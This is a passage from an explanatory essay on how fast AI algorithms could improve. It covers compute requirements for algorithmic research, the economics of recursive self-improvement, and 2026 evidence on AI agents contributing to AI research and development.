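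How long this would take depends on the size of the first impressive system. If it ran on ten data-centre chips, as Byrnes imagines, a 300-fold increase would need 3,000 chips, which many companies already have. If it filled the largest available cluster, as Greenblatt thinks more likely, a 300-fold increase would take about two years and a 38,000-fold increase nearly four years at the frontier's recent pace of fifteenfold a year.

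The commenter who suggested that the brain's algorithm might contain twenty separate innovations also objected that the first few might produce an AI that was hugely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the others could then take years. But Byrnes believes that partial versions could do nothing that language models can't. If so, his count would not start during those years, which makes his estimate partly a claim about what people will notice.

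### How close researchers come to the limit

This disagreement stems from a more general one about machine learning. Some people think researchers working on a problem soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Others think there are always many improvements left, which would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but would take thousands of person-years to find.

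In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes associates Christiano with the belief that researchers quickly approach the limit set by their hardware. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results in about three years. That is about 60 person-years to make up for 27 years of research by a whole field. This belief is compatible with Christiano's expectation of gradual progress, because if researchers always stay close to the hardware limit, progress will follow the hardware, which improves steadily.

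Two of Byrnes's judgments support the same belief. He estimates that the core algorithm has improved at most tenfold since 2018. He also guesses that better engineering around the algorithm might make a rough first version 20 times faster on the same hardware, but that only about a threefold speedup would remain possible many months later. Developers would therefore get most of the gain early.

The public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly is a rare case where someone has estimated the work involved. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1 percent speedup, most of it spent on failed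 ideas. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 such gains compounded, so at that rate the full speedup took about 5,600 hours, or just under three person-years.

This supports Byrnes's claim about the amount of work but is evidence against the idea that researchers were already near the limit. GPT-2 was five years old and thoroughly studied when the contest began, yet a 33-fold speedup was still possible. Faster code explains little of the speedup, since *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that nearly all the gains came from training with fewer operations. Image recognition also had room to improve, with efficiency rising 44-fold in the seven years after AlexNet. However, METR considers its figure of 16 hours very uncertain, and contestants could borrow ideas that other people had spent years developing. They could also test an idea in minutes, whereas improvements to the largest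 models can take weeks to test.

Byrnes expects his algorithm to be quicker to refine than language models were, because experiments would be cheap and developers would not first have to build huge data centres and train specialists, as they did between the first GPT and GPT-4. But if the first version needed a large cluster, each experiment would be slow and expensive, and the contest would be a poor guide to how quickly the algorithm could be refined.

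### Research with limited compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. For each improvement, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

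| Improvement | Total operations | Chip speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training data structures over many chips) | negligible | 50,000 |

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation. Many changes of this kind give the same mathematical result as the older code, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model, though a short test might need many chips.

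Barnett then found that researchers could still have made about half of the improvements if their total operations had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Byrnes's imagined group with ten H100s could therefore have done much of the published research behind two leading open models.

The true requirements could be higher or lower than the totals. The totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies keep secret. But researchers under a limit would also use their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer. Among improvements that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which is the limit that one proposed international agreement would set for a single training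 run. A cap could therefore slow future research even if it would have done little to slow past research.

Counting improvements also gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson thinks improvements that help mainly at large scale account for perhaps 99 percent of the total past gain. Nearly all of the ones he found were the Transformer or its derivatives. In his team's tests on a 165-million-parameter model, three improvements that help at any scale together gave only a 3.5-fold gain.

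But the Transformer's inventors used less than a 7,000th of the compute that later went into GPT-3. Even an improvement that depends on scale can be discovered with little compute, although proving its full value takes much more. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, similarly argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A limit on compute would probably delay the confirmation of a major new algorithm more than its discovery.

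### When improvement feeds on itself

AI systems could shorten the interval by doing some of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up by itself only if each gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty. This condition corresponds to p > 1 in the earlier equation for a system that rewrites itself.

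*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, turns this into a condition that people could measure:

r × s × k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI labour. The number s is the proportional increase in research effort produced by one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The team estimates r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and k at 6.5. With these estimates, the condition holds if s is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

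For example, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Because r is 1, research effort must also triple to keep progress at the same pace. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, 7 points multiply it by about 1.9, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If each point raises it by 20 percent, 7 points multiply it by about 3.7, and progress accelerates.

The team estimates that each additional point now raises engineers' productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The team therefore concludes that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though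 it thinks the effect of each point has been increasing.

Small changes to the inputs could reverse this conclusion. The team cites one estimate that software progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 or 8 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself. But the team acknowledges that the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey, would amount to only about 4 percent per point. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

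An acceleration could also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the other parts would soon take up most of the resources, as with Hanson's modules. The economists call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect the largest where a computer can check each change with little compute, as in making existing code run faster. New architectures take much more compute to test. Experiments could be another bottleneck, because even an AI that did all the thinking instantly would have to wait for them to finish. One estimate is that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

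### Tuning and discovery in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude finished that 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true effect could be larger.

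Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. The company's contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. He needs those assumptions because research output doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of code.

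OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

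The clearest outside evidence concerns tuning a known method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave two coding agents two weeks to improve the optimizer in the GPT-2 contest (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Runs averaged only 1.4 chip-hours each, and the target loss gave the agents a clear test of success.

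Agents have contributed less to the contest as a whole. METR found four official records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent, each alongside a person, and described the agents' contributions as "relatively shallow". All four used systems that specialist teams had built for machine-learning research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. If this comparison holds, an agent might make a burst of improvements and then slow down once the easy ones were done.

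Evidence that AI can discover a fundamentally different method is much weaker. Prime Intellect later tested newer models without internet access, partly because earlier agents might have relied too much on other people's entries. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ideas similar to published ones. The AI system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention likewise found only variants that scored slightly higher than existing designs.

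AI models' research judgement seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next experiment is easier than inventing a new learning algorithm. Benchmarks provide little evidence about the harder task because, as METR points out, an agent could solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

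Once people had made the discovery, AI could still speed up the development of a leading system, because much of the remaining work would be tuning. Greenblatt suggested that the first version of a brain-like algorithm might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. At the contest's rate of 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, a thousandfold improvement would take between five and six person-years, well within Byrnes's range, and agents could do part of the work. But this estimate assumes that later gains are as easy to find as earlier ones and that experiments continue to need little compute. At the 2 × 10²² operations Byrnes imagines for a full training run, 10,000 runs would take DeepSeek's 2,048 chips about nine years. The agents would have to do most of their tuning on smaller versions, and some of the improvements they found would probably fail at full size.
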